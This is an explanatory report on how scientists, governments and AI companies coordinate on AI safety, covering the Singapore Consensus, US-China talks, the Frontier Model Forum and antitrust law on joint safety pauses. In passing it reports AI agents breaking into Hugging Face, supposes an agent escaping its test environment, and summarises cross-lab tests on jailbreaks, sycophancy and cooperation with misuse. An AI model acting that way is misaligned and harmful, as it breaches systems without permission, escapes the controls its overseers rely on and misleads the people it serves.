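- **Risk assessment** means finding out how likely and how severe a harm is. It includes building secure facilities where outsiders can test a model without being able to steal it.
- **Development** means specifying what a system should do, designing it to do that, and verifying that it does.
- **Control** means monitoring a system once people are using it, and stepping in when something goes wrong.

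For a model that might help with cyberattacks, assessment researchers would measure how much help it gives, development researchers would try to train it to refuse, and control researchers would build a monitor that detects and stops attacks. If one layer fails, another may still work.

Song and colleagues also point to "areas of mutual interest", where competitors lose little by sharing what they know. They compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about aviation safety. One of their examples is risk thresholds, since two developers can agree on how much help with a cyberattack is too much without revealing how they train their models.

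The authors describe rounds of comments on the report but no vote, so readers can't tell who disagreed or about what. They also left out AI policy research, and researchers can easily agree that better tests deserve funding while disagreeing about whether a government should be able to block a release. The American complaint in Paris was about excessive regulation, which the Singapore text doesn't deal with. So Tegmark was right that experts from China, the United States and Europe agree on a good deal, but they don't necessarily agree on the questions that divided the governments.

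### What changed in 2026

The organisers called the first edition a "living document" on the Singapore Conference on AI's page for the report, and updated it a year later. According to IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026*, the second meeting took place on 17–19 May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended, up from 11 the year before.

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth area, societal resilience, which had been a small part of control in 2025. It covers preparing the rest of society for AI failures and misuse, for example by repairing software quickly when AI finds many new weaknesses in it. They added it because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

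They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, which are systems that can act with little supervision. One of its ten principles is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that books flights, for instance, shouldn't be able to read the company's payroll. Another principle is interruptibility, the ability to stop an agent partway through a task.

The most practical addition for officials may be a short note that regroups the research by policy area, such as biological weapons, child safety or mental health. A minister responsible for children would not think to look under "pretraining data filters". According to the note, these filters can remove abuse images from training data, the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt it.

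That comes close to policy advice, although the paper says it is not a policy document. Its summary goes further, saying that many recent incidents were preventable with existing methods, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability for developers.

Industry had a larger role in the drafting this time. The steering committee grew to 14 people, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and an official from IMDA. The contributors included employees of Alibaba, ByteDance, Ant Group and Huawei, while the 2025 list had nobody from China's large technology companies. The sentence about accountability was included anyway, but it doesn't mention any particular law or penalty, so it would have been easy for a company to accept.

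### Meetings of the AI safety institutes

Government testing centres also meet to compare methods. Ten of them launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and first met in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, the date on the network's *Mission statement* (2024). The members came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. These meetings are official, but many of the people who do the institutes' work are technologists, and the subject matter is closer to that of a research workshop than a summit.

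The network met in San Diego in early December 2025, around the time of another large machine-learning conference there. It then changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a return to long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the dropped word in its headline.

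The American and British members had already dropped "safety" from their names that year, so the network may have followed them. The narrower name also describes work that all the members can still do together. They can agree on how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge even if they disagree about what to do when a model fails the test. The network has since met in Seoul and published a document on best practice for evaluations, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

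### Unofficial talks between Chinese and Western scientists

China was not among the network's founders, but some Chinese and Western scientists still meet privately through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. Each meeting produced a statement. Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, signed the first three, and Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice.

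The Beijing statement proposed red lines, meaning systems that no developer should be allowed to build. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* says these include systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. A further proposal would require developers to show their own governments that a system won't cross those lines. Countries could also make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards.

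A trade official would find it much harder to suggest that last idea, because the other side would take it as an opening offer and other ministries at home would want to know who had approved it. A professor can suggest it over dinner and drop it the next morning. Scientists can also admit that nobody in their own country knows how to test reliably for deception, which a diplomat might see as revealing a weakness.

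Private experts can't commit a government to anything, and they normally can't discuss secret intelligence. Scientists who depend on a government for a salary or a research grant may also be careful about contradicting it, even in a private meeting.

The signatures show that eminent scientists in both China and the West worry about losing control of AI. People who disagree have little reason to attend or sign, so the signatures don't show how common that worry is. A survey of researchers in both places would measure that better.

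It's even harder to show that such talks influence policy. Private discussions leave few public records, and the same people take part in several initiatives. Bengio takes part in IDAIS, chairs the international science report and helps to steer the Singapore Consensus, and Yao has also joined the Singapore committee. A minister who adopts one of their ideas could have got it from any of these initiatives or from a newspaper.

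The incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, for example, resembles the earlier proposals in Noema, which included incident reporting and contingency plans, but the resemblance is weak evidence that IDAIS influenced the agreement. Two months before the agreement, hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That would have given both governments a reason to want a channel even if no scientist had suggested one. A negotiator's account of where the idea came from would be much better evidence.

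### The official dialogue between the United States and China

AI first came up in trade talks. In September 2026, US and Chinese economic negotiators had "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges that included AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trump and President Xi Jinping met a few days later and agreed to a regular dialogue, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. It was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and to cover the risks and benefits of AI (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

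The incident channel is a separate part of the agreement. The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the White House didn't say when the channel would start working, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* had some suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into computer systems in either country without permission. He set out what would have to happen first:

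1. Each government requires its own large AI companies to report serious incidents.
2. The two governments agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.
3. Each side probably assigns technical staff to the channel.

Washington can warn Beijing about an accident at an American company only after the company has disclosed it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

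These plans are modest compared with the red lines and market rules that the IDAIS scientists discussed. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the summit's limited results might already be about as much as US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides wary of cooperating. McGuire still expected talks to help each government understand the risks and to build some confidence between them.

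In November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the work had begun with the creation of the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them. His remarks don't show whether the meeting due by November took place.

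## How do rival AI developers talk to each other about safety, and what does competition law allow?

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in its model has reason to suspect that its rivals' models share it, because the companies build their systems in similar ways. Warning the rivals could prevent an accident. US law lets competitors exchange such warnings but is much stricter about agreements on what to sell or when to sell it. The largest developers have had an association since 2023, two of them have tested each other's models, and in 2026 three of them began planning a standards body.

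### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum is a non-profit association funded by its members. Representatives of the member companies sit on its board, and an executive director, Chris Meserole, runs the staff. The forum can't inspect or punish its members, so it mainly brings specialists together and publishes papers on methods, such as how to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge.

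In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information on three subjects:

- **Flaws** that could make a model unsafe, such as a form of words that gets past its safeguards.
- **Threats**, such as an attempt to steal or tamper with a model.
- **Capabilities of concern**, meaning signs that a model could help someone cause large-scale harm.

The lawyers at six large companies evidently thought competition law allowed this much. Outsiders can't tell how much the members have shared since then, because the exchanges are private.

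A channel for the largest developers also leaves out other companies that may need a warning. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by AI agents, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI came forward five days later. Hugging Face is not a frontier developer, so the forum would have had no particular reason to include it. The US government can run a wider channel. On 14 July the White House announced a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which coordinates work on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers.

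### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company gave the other access through its ordinary programming interface and relaxed some of the models' usual safeguards, as developers often do for government testers.

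Anthropic mostly put the models in simulated situations where they could misbehave. It reported that o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, behaved as well as or better than its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. All the models except o3 showed some sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often and gave more wrong answers.

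These results are useful partly because some of them were unflattering to the company that published them. Anthropic had no commercial reason to report that a rival's models behaved as well as its own. But each company chose its own tests, developed while working on its own models, so the scores don't fairly rank the models. The models were also already on sale, so the tests couldn't inform the decision to release them.

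The exercise raised little difficulty under competition law. Neither company promised to change a model, delay a launch or follow the other's advice, and anyone could read the results.

### The plan for a standards body

In 2026 the companies began to discuss a more permanent arrangement, and the US government had a similar idea. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, with input from industry, to vet the safety of AI models. Lau and colleagues recounted that the proposal was based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers.

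Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for coordination between AI companies on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work three days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) described it as a self-regulatory body, also on FINRA's model. An industry runs such a body itself to set and enforce rules for its members.

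Stan reported that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order stalled. By late September they were planning to set up a Standards Authority for Frontier AI on their own. Unnamed people cited in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) said the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December. The White House Accord promises regular meetings between the companies, but the steps that officials and the six signatories agreed to on 3 December concern each company's own safety team, auditor and board committee, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company could complete all of these steps without joining a shared body.

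The companies' leaders have also begun asking for more than self-regulation. On 30 November Amodei called for Congress to require audits and other safety checks. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote, as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. The plan for a standards body could still go ahead, since Congress may take years to act or may decide to use such a body. But one of the three companies behind the plan now says that voluntary rules won't make everyone comply.

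### How FINRA differs from the planned AI body

Congress first authorised brokers to regulate themselves through a national association in 1938. More than 3,000 member firms fund the present association, FINRA. Most of its power comes from federal law and from its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), although it looks like a private club.

| | FINRA | The AI body, as planned in autumn 2026 |
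|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join | No law requires a developer to join |
| Rules | FINRA writes them, and most need the SEC's approval | Members would write standards that no agency approves |
| Discipline | FINRA can fine, suspend or bar a broker, who can appeal to the SEC and then to a court | Members could accept penalties by contract, or expel one another |
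| Supervision | The SEC inspects FINRA and can change its rules | None by the government |

A broker that FINRA expels generally loses the right to do business with the public, but an AI developer that left the Standards Authority, or never joined, could go on training and selling models as before. The Authority would therefore find it hardest to discipline the company most likely to ignore a safety rule.

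Customers could supply some of the missing pressure. If hospitals and banks refused to buy models that hadn't met the body's standard, a developer would lose money by staying outside the body. Their refusal wouldn't affect a model that a company keeps for its own use.

The SEC's supervision also protects brokers' self-regulation from competition law. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to a Texas broker, without giving him a reason or a hearing. The SEC had no power to review that order, and the Supreme Court held that the exchange had broken competition law. In later cases the court gave exchanges more freedom over practices that the SEC did supervise. An AI body with no government supervisor could not expect the same protection if it excluded a company.

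### What competition law forbids

The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust (competition) law. Section 1 prohibits agreements between separate businesses that unreasonably restrain trade, whether they are informal understandings or signed contracts. Two companies that slow down for their own reasons have not broken section 1, even if each is watching the other, because they have not made an agreement.

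Courts condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, without considering the reasons for them, because experience shows that they almost always hurt customers. These can include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it.

Safety does not automatically count as one of those benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety in that trade, because Congress had already chosen competition as the general rule and anyone who wanted an exception had to ask Congress.

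The Justice Department can prosecute the worst antitrust violations as crimes, and customers or competitors who win a private lawsuit can recover three times their losses. Other countries have their own rules, so permission from the US government would not protect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, from the British or European authorities.

Companies may, however, jointly ask a government for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors. Courts protect such lobbying. So three developers can together ask Congress to require a pause, but they run a legal risk if they agree on the same pause among themselves.

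### Three agreements compared

Suppose three developers sell most of the advanced models that businesses use. An AI agent at one developer escapes its test environment by exploiting a flaw in widely used software. The three companies meet to discuss what to do.

**They share an incident report.** The first company tells the others how the agent got out, what signs it left and how to fix the software. Each company then decides for itself what to do. Customers get safer products and the companies compete as before, so the legal risk is low.

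The risk would grow if the report included commercial plans. Telling rivals "We have repaired the flaw" is useful for safety, but adding "so our next model will come out in March at a lower price" helps them plan their own launches and prices. A lawyer can remove such commercial details before the report goes out. The company can also publish the report, which gives small developers the same warning.

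**They adopt a common test.** All three agree to measure whether their agents can escape a standard test environment, and to publish the results. A shared test can help competition, because a bank choosing between two models can compare their scores. Courts would normally apply the rule of reason.

This agreement is riskier than the first because it can affect companies that had no part in writing it. The three might choose a test that suits their own models or is expensive. A $5 million test would take 0.025% of the annual income of a company with $20 billion a year, and half that of a start-up with $10 million. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made a similar complaint about the safety rules Amodei proposed, saying they would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Ya Libnan.

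The risk grows further if the companies persuade cloud providers to refuse anyone who hasn't passed the test. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a standards association's meeting with new members to vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that competition law applied to their actions. An open process in which small companies and independent experts help write the test reduces this risk.

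If three rival developers each promise not to start training their next model for 60 days, they have made an agreement about their own future products. A customer who would have had a better model in June must wait until August, and can't get one sooner by switching to another of the three. This looks much like an agreement to limit output, which courts may condemn without hearing the reasons for it.

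The companies would answer that nobody should want a model that breaks into hospitals' computers to be released quickly. That argument is serious, but it closely resembles the one the engineers lost with. It would be stronger if the delay were part of a specific joint project, for example if the companies needed 60 days to repair the software they all use and resumed training as soon as they finished. No court appears to have ruled on a safety pause by AI developers, so nobody can be sure which approach a judge would take.

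A pause also requires more checking than the other two agreements. Each company would want evidence that the others had stopped, such as records of how they were using their computers. Those records could reveal the size of the next model or when it will be ready, facts that competitors should avoid exchanging. An outside inspector who reports only whether each company has kept its promise would reduce that problem.

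The same delay is far less legally risky when one company chooses it alone. Ya Libnan reported that Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. Anthropic bears the consequences, and its customers can go to OpenAI. Congress could also lawfully impose a delay on all developers. Amodei has suggested such a delay, of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to develop the next.

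### A lawsuit over the alleged slowdown

AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (21 September 2026) describes a case in which customers claim that the four developers coordinated to slow AI development. The customers say this could harm people who pay for subscriptions. They sued before any company had announced a joint pause.

The date suggests a link to Amodei's call for companies to pace their work, published nine days earlier. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported the general direction. These four men lead the four companies in the lawsuit.

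Companies can publicly agree with an essay without making a deal to slow down. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make a real agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors isn't enough. The private talks about a standards body show that the companies had the opportunity to make a deal, but not that they made one. Each company also had its own reasons for caution after the summer's incidents. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the companies broke the law, but it suggests their lawyers have reason to worry, since even an unsuccessful case is expensive and can force companies to hand over private messages.

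### Do the companies need an exemption?

Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that developers could coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said that the companies' current talks didn't need one. Both could be right. Talks about common standards resemble the first two agreements in the example, which existing law usually allows if the companies are careful. Amodei also wants companies to coordinate the pace of development, which is closer to the third agreement.

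The size of the request is also in dispute. In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. An exemption that covers few companies and risks can still be broad in what it permits. Allowing three companies to stop training together, even for only two months, would be a large exception to competition law.

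The administration calls making it harder for new competitors to enter a market "moat-digging". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned of barriers to smaller rivals. He also doubts that companies are sincere when they ask for more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. But a company might sincerely want both a law that binds everyone and permission to cooperate until Congress passes it. It might equally prefer to write the rules with its rivals and hope that Congress then loses interest. Ferguson can't tell which from the requests alone, so the terms of any exemption matter more than the companies' motives.

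Aidan Gomez of Cohere said that the leading companies could use such cooperation to entrench their lead. Cohere competes with them, so he has a stake too. Whether he is right depends on the kind of agreement. If the three leaders stop training for 60 days and nobody else does, Cohere gains 60 days to catch up. If the leaders instead write an expensive test and persuade customers to insist on it, Cohere has to pay for the test and loses ground. An exemption for pauses could therefore harm small competitors less than one for standards, although pauses do more direct harm to customers.

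Outside the industry, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether a coordinated slowdown is ordinary safety cooperation, which existing law can distinguish from a cartel, or needs more than existing law provides.

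Companies can also reduce their risk under existing law. They can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge it. A favourable letter would help, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs like the subscribers. A 1984 law also lets companies register a joint research project with the government, so that they face ordinary damages instead of triple damages if someone later sues them over it. Both options suit a shared test much better than an agreement to stop training.

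### The Banks-Schiff bill

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed an exemption on 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. They presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), published by Banks's office, describes how Chinese groups reportedly used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy American models. They did this through distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. If OpenAI and Google can compare suspicious accounts, each can spot a campaign that would look small from its own data alone.

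The bill would permit much more than that. Under the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), companies could do two things without breaking antitrust law:

1. Share information or assistance, including software, data and staff, about a listed security risk.
2. Agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI in order to reduce such a risk, if they first send written notice to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division.

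The listed risks include theft by a hostile state, help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer monitor or shut down. Self-improving AI is also listed if it makes one of those outcomes substantially more likely. The list omits harm to teenagers' mental health, so companies that jointly delayed a chatbot for that reason would get no protection.

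The first permission would cover the incident report in the earlier example. It would probably cover a common test too, because the bill includes cooperation on evaluating and testing risks. But if the companies also agreed to hold back any model that failed, they would be limiting releases and would need to send a notice. The 60-day delay would clearly require a notice too.

Security would have to be the exclusive purpose, which the bill defines as allowing no more than an "insubstantial part" for any other purpose. A company could still be sued, and it would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and for that purpose. A single email saying that a pause would give the sales team time to catch up could defeat the defence.

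Other parts of the bill are looser. Companies would file a notice rather than an application, so they could stop training without waiting for an answer. The bill sets no maximum length for a pause. It also keeps the notices secret from the public, so a start-up or a customer might not learn that its suppliers had agreed to slow down. It makes sense to keep the details of an unrepaired flaw secret, but it's harder to justify hiding that the agreement exists.

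The bill's ban on price-fixing is also narrower than its sponsors suggest. Banks's office says the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, market division and boycotts, but in the text that prohibition applies only to the first permission, for sharing. A price-fixing deal disguised as a delay should still fail the exclusive-purpose test, though an explicit ban covering both permissions would be safer.

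The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies couldn't prove their purpose, or if the agreement would probably increase the listed risks overall. An official could use the second ground to ask the court to end a pause by American companies, arguing that the pause would let a Chinese developer build a dangerous model first.

Google was the only frontier developer among the supporters Banks's office quoted. The others included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, argued that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a fair argument for the first permission, although the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 agreement suggests the excuse was already rather weak.

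Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The exemption does not seem to have lasted, since by mid-September Gold's headline said senators had "sought" it. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill on 1 December, and the AI measures that *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes as candidates for it concern chip exports to China.

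The separate Banks-Schiff bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July, and wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) records no later step. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Its supporters could then reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, putting Schiff in the Senate majority. George Whitesides, one of two House members Google thanked for their work on the proposal, now co-chairs a new bipartisan group of House members that plans to help write AI laws.

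## How do technologists advise a government from the inside?

A government can also appoint technologists to its own councils or hire them. They may then see secret information, and many have to follow rules about their investments. How far officials can rely on their advice still depends on what the advisers own, who can dismiss them, and whether outsiders can read what they recommend.

| Position | Who appoints | Pay | Access | Conflict-of-interest rules | Power |
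|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of an advisory council, such as the US president's science council | The president or a minister | Usually none | Meetings, staff briefings, sometimes the president | Usually the conflict law, with generous exemptions | Recommends |
| Member of a temporary commission, such as the US National Security Commission on AI | Congress and cabinet secretaries | Depends on the law that created it | Briefings by officials, some of them secret | Much the same as for a council | Recommends, then disbands |
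| Part-time special adviser, such as David Sacks | The president | Optional, for up to 130 days a year | Frequent contact with the people who decide | The full conflict law, unless an official waives it | None formally, but can draft policy |
| Full-time technical employee, such as a tester at a safety institute | The agency | A government salary | Unreleased models and, with clearance, intelligence | The full conflict law, which often means selling shares | Produces test results and advice |

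### The president's science council

Trump re-established the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) in January 2025. His order, as quoted in the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*, calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation". The council can have up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Launches PCAST to Restore American Leadership* (2025).

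He took 14 months to appoint the council's first 13 members. In February, Foushee (2026), a Democratic congresswoman, wrote with other members of Congress to the council's co-chairs, asking for more transparency about it. He made the appointments on 25 March.

Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, pointed out that 12 of the 13 members of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) are executives, former executives or investors. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The only university scientist is John Martinis, a quantum physicist. In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The other five ran research or technology departments, so they were closer to the technical work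 than most chief executives are.

The contrast with Joe Biden's council is just as sharp. R&D World reported that 20 of the council's 30 members belonged to the National Academies, which elect leading American scientists, engineers and doctors.

The administration's reasons for the new council are mainly economic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and a co-chair, said it would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers and on keeping the United States in the lead. Sacks, the other co-chair, spoke of recommendations that would ensure America "leads—and wins" in AI. The choice of members makes some sense for that purpose, because two run nuclear energy companies and two run chip companies, and they know what is delaying the construction of reactors and data centres.

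Critics object to the members' financial interests. Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, told a reporter that nearly all of them have a direct financial stake in the policies they advise on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. Deborah Stine, who worked for the council under Barack Obama, was less surprised by the council's membership because she thinks such councils usually reflect the president's priorities.

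The list is also weak on AI safety, because none of the 13 is known for research on the subject and none works for OpenAI or Anthropic. Zuckerberg and Brin can ask their companies' researchers for help, but the government then gets the findings through someone with a much larger stake than the researchers have.

R&D World expected the council's first recommendations within 90 days, by late June. The council does not appear to have published any on AI safety by early December.

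### Balance and openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most groups of outsiders who advise the US executive branch. An agency must give such a committee a public charter, announce its meetings in advance, normally let the public attend, and make its minutes and working papers available. The membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and the agency must guard against undue influence by special interests.

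Biden's science council, PCAST, followed this procedure in April 2024, when it discussed a report on using AI in scientific research. According to its *Meeting Minutes* (2025), the council streamed the session online, so a researcher who thought the report was wrong could watch the members discuss it before they voted.

The act has large gaps. A committee can close a meeting to discuss secret information, and a small working group can prepare recommendations in private if the full committee then considers them. Balance is also harder to enforce than openness. A judge can easily tell whether an agency has released the minutes, but judges have disagreed about whether a court can decide which points of view a committee is missing.

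Congress also lets the secretary of homeland security exempt the department's committees from the act. In April 2024 the secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, announced an AI Safety and Security Board with 22 members. Thirteen ran companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Six came from universities, research groups and civil rights organisations, and three held public office. Company leaders had a majority here too, but people who study discrimination or privacy could challenge them directly.

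In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, for using AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. It divided the work of preventing accidents among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. Under the framework, for example, a developer should test a model for dangerous capabilities, and a power company should keep a person in charge of decisions that could cut off electricity. Two months later Trump took office, and the department ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, including the board, which had lasted about nine months.

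### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress can give an advisory group a firmer legal basis by creating it through legislation, as it did with the National Security Commission on AI in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The other 14 commissioners included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. Oracle's Safra Catz now sits on Trump's science council.

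At first, the commission met behind closed doors and refused requests for its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued. In December 2019 a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was a government agency under the Freedom of Information Act, so it had to answer requests for documents. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission then opened meetings to the public and released its records.

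Those rulings did not reveal what Schmidt owned, because members of advisory groups generally report their finances to the government confidentially. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and organisations connected with him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no sign that he had broken any rules.

The commission's final report, published in March 2021, recommended raising non-military federal spending on AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. That could have benefited companies Schmidt had invested in, though many people without such investments also wanted more research. Most readers didn't know about his investments, which they needed to know to decide how much independent support to look for.

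### Conflict-of-interest law and David Sacks

A US criminal law bars federal employees from working on a "particular matter" that would affect their own finances, or those of their spouse or employer. The term covers contracts and also rules aimed at one industry. An official who owns a large stake in Nvidia therefore can't help write export rules for AI chips, but can work on a plan for teaching mathematics.

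The same law covers "special government employees", whom the government expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The ban does not apply to someone who joins a committee to represent an industry rather than to give their own judgement, because that person is not an employee.

An official can also waive the ban in writing if a person's financial interest is too small to be likely to affect their work. For members of advisory committees, the government only has to decide that its need for the person outweighs the conflict. A standing exemption also lets committee members work on general policy that affects their employer in the same way as its competitors. Without some exceptions, the government would struggle to find advisers from the chip industry.

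Sacks was a venture capitalist when Trump appointed him as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In 2025 the White House gave him two waivers, one for each subject, which noted that he had sold or was selling many of his holdings. In November of that year, The New York Times reported that he still had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. It also said that his public filings didn't give the value of his remaining AI and cryptocurrency stakes. A spokeswoman for Sacks denied that he had a conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules.

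The value of the adviser's investments would be a better measure of his conflict of interest than their number, because 400 tiny stakes could matter less to him than one large one. The public could not see that value. A waiver rests on an official's judgement that the interest is small, and outsiders need the figures to check that judgement.

Sacks reached his 130-day limit in March 2026, according to *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), and said he would instead make recommendations as co-chair of the science council. Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council* had quoted a White House adviser who expected him to also keep his old duties. Later reports, including an Associated Press article from November, treat him as having left the job. He can still advise the president, but he no longer has the job that put him in daily contact with the officials who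 write AI policy.

Collin Burns lost his job running the government's testing centre even though he had given up his Anthropic shares. Some in the administration thought the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The conflict-of-interest law can make a person sell shares or stay out of a decision, but it has little effect on whom a president trusts.

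### Britain hires researchers

The British government set up a technical team in 2023, partly because it had almost nobody who could examine a frontier model. It announced £100 million for the team, which became the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in June chose Ian Hogarth as chairman. Hogarth had invested in dozens of AI start-ups and owned a stake in Anthropic. He had also just written an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI".

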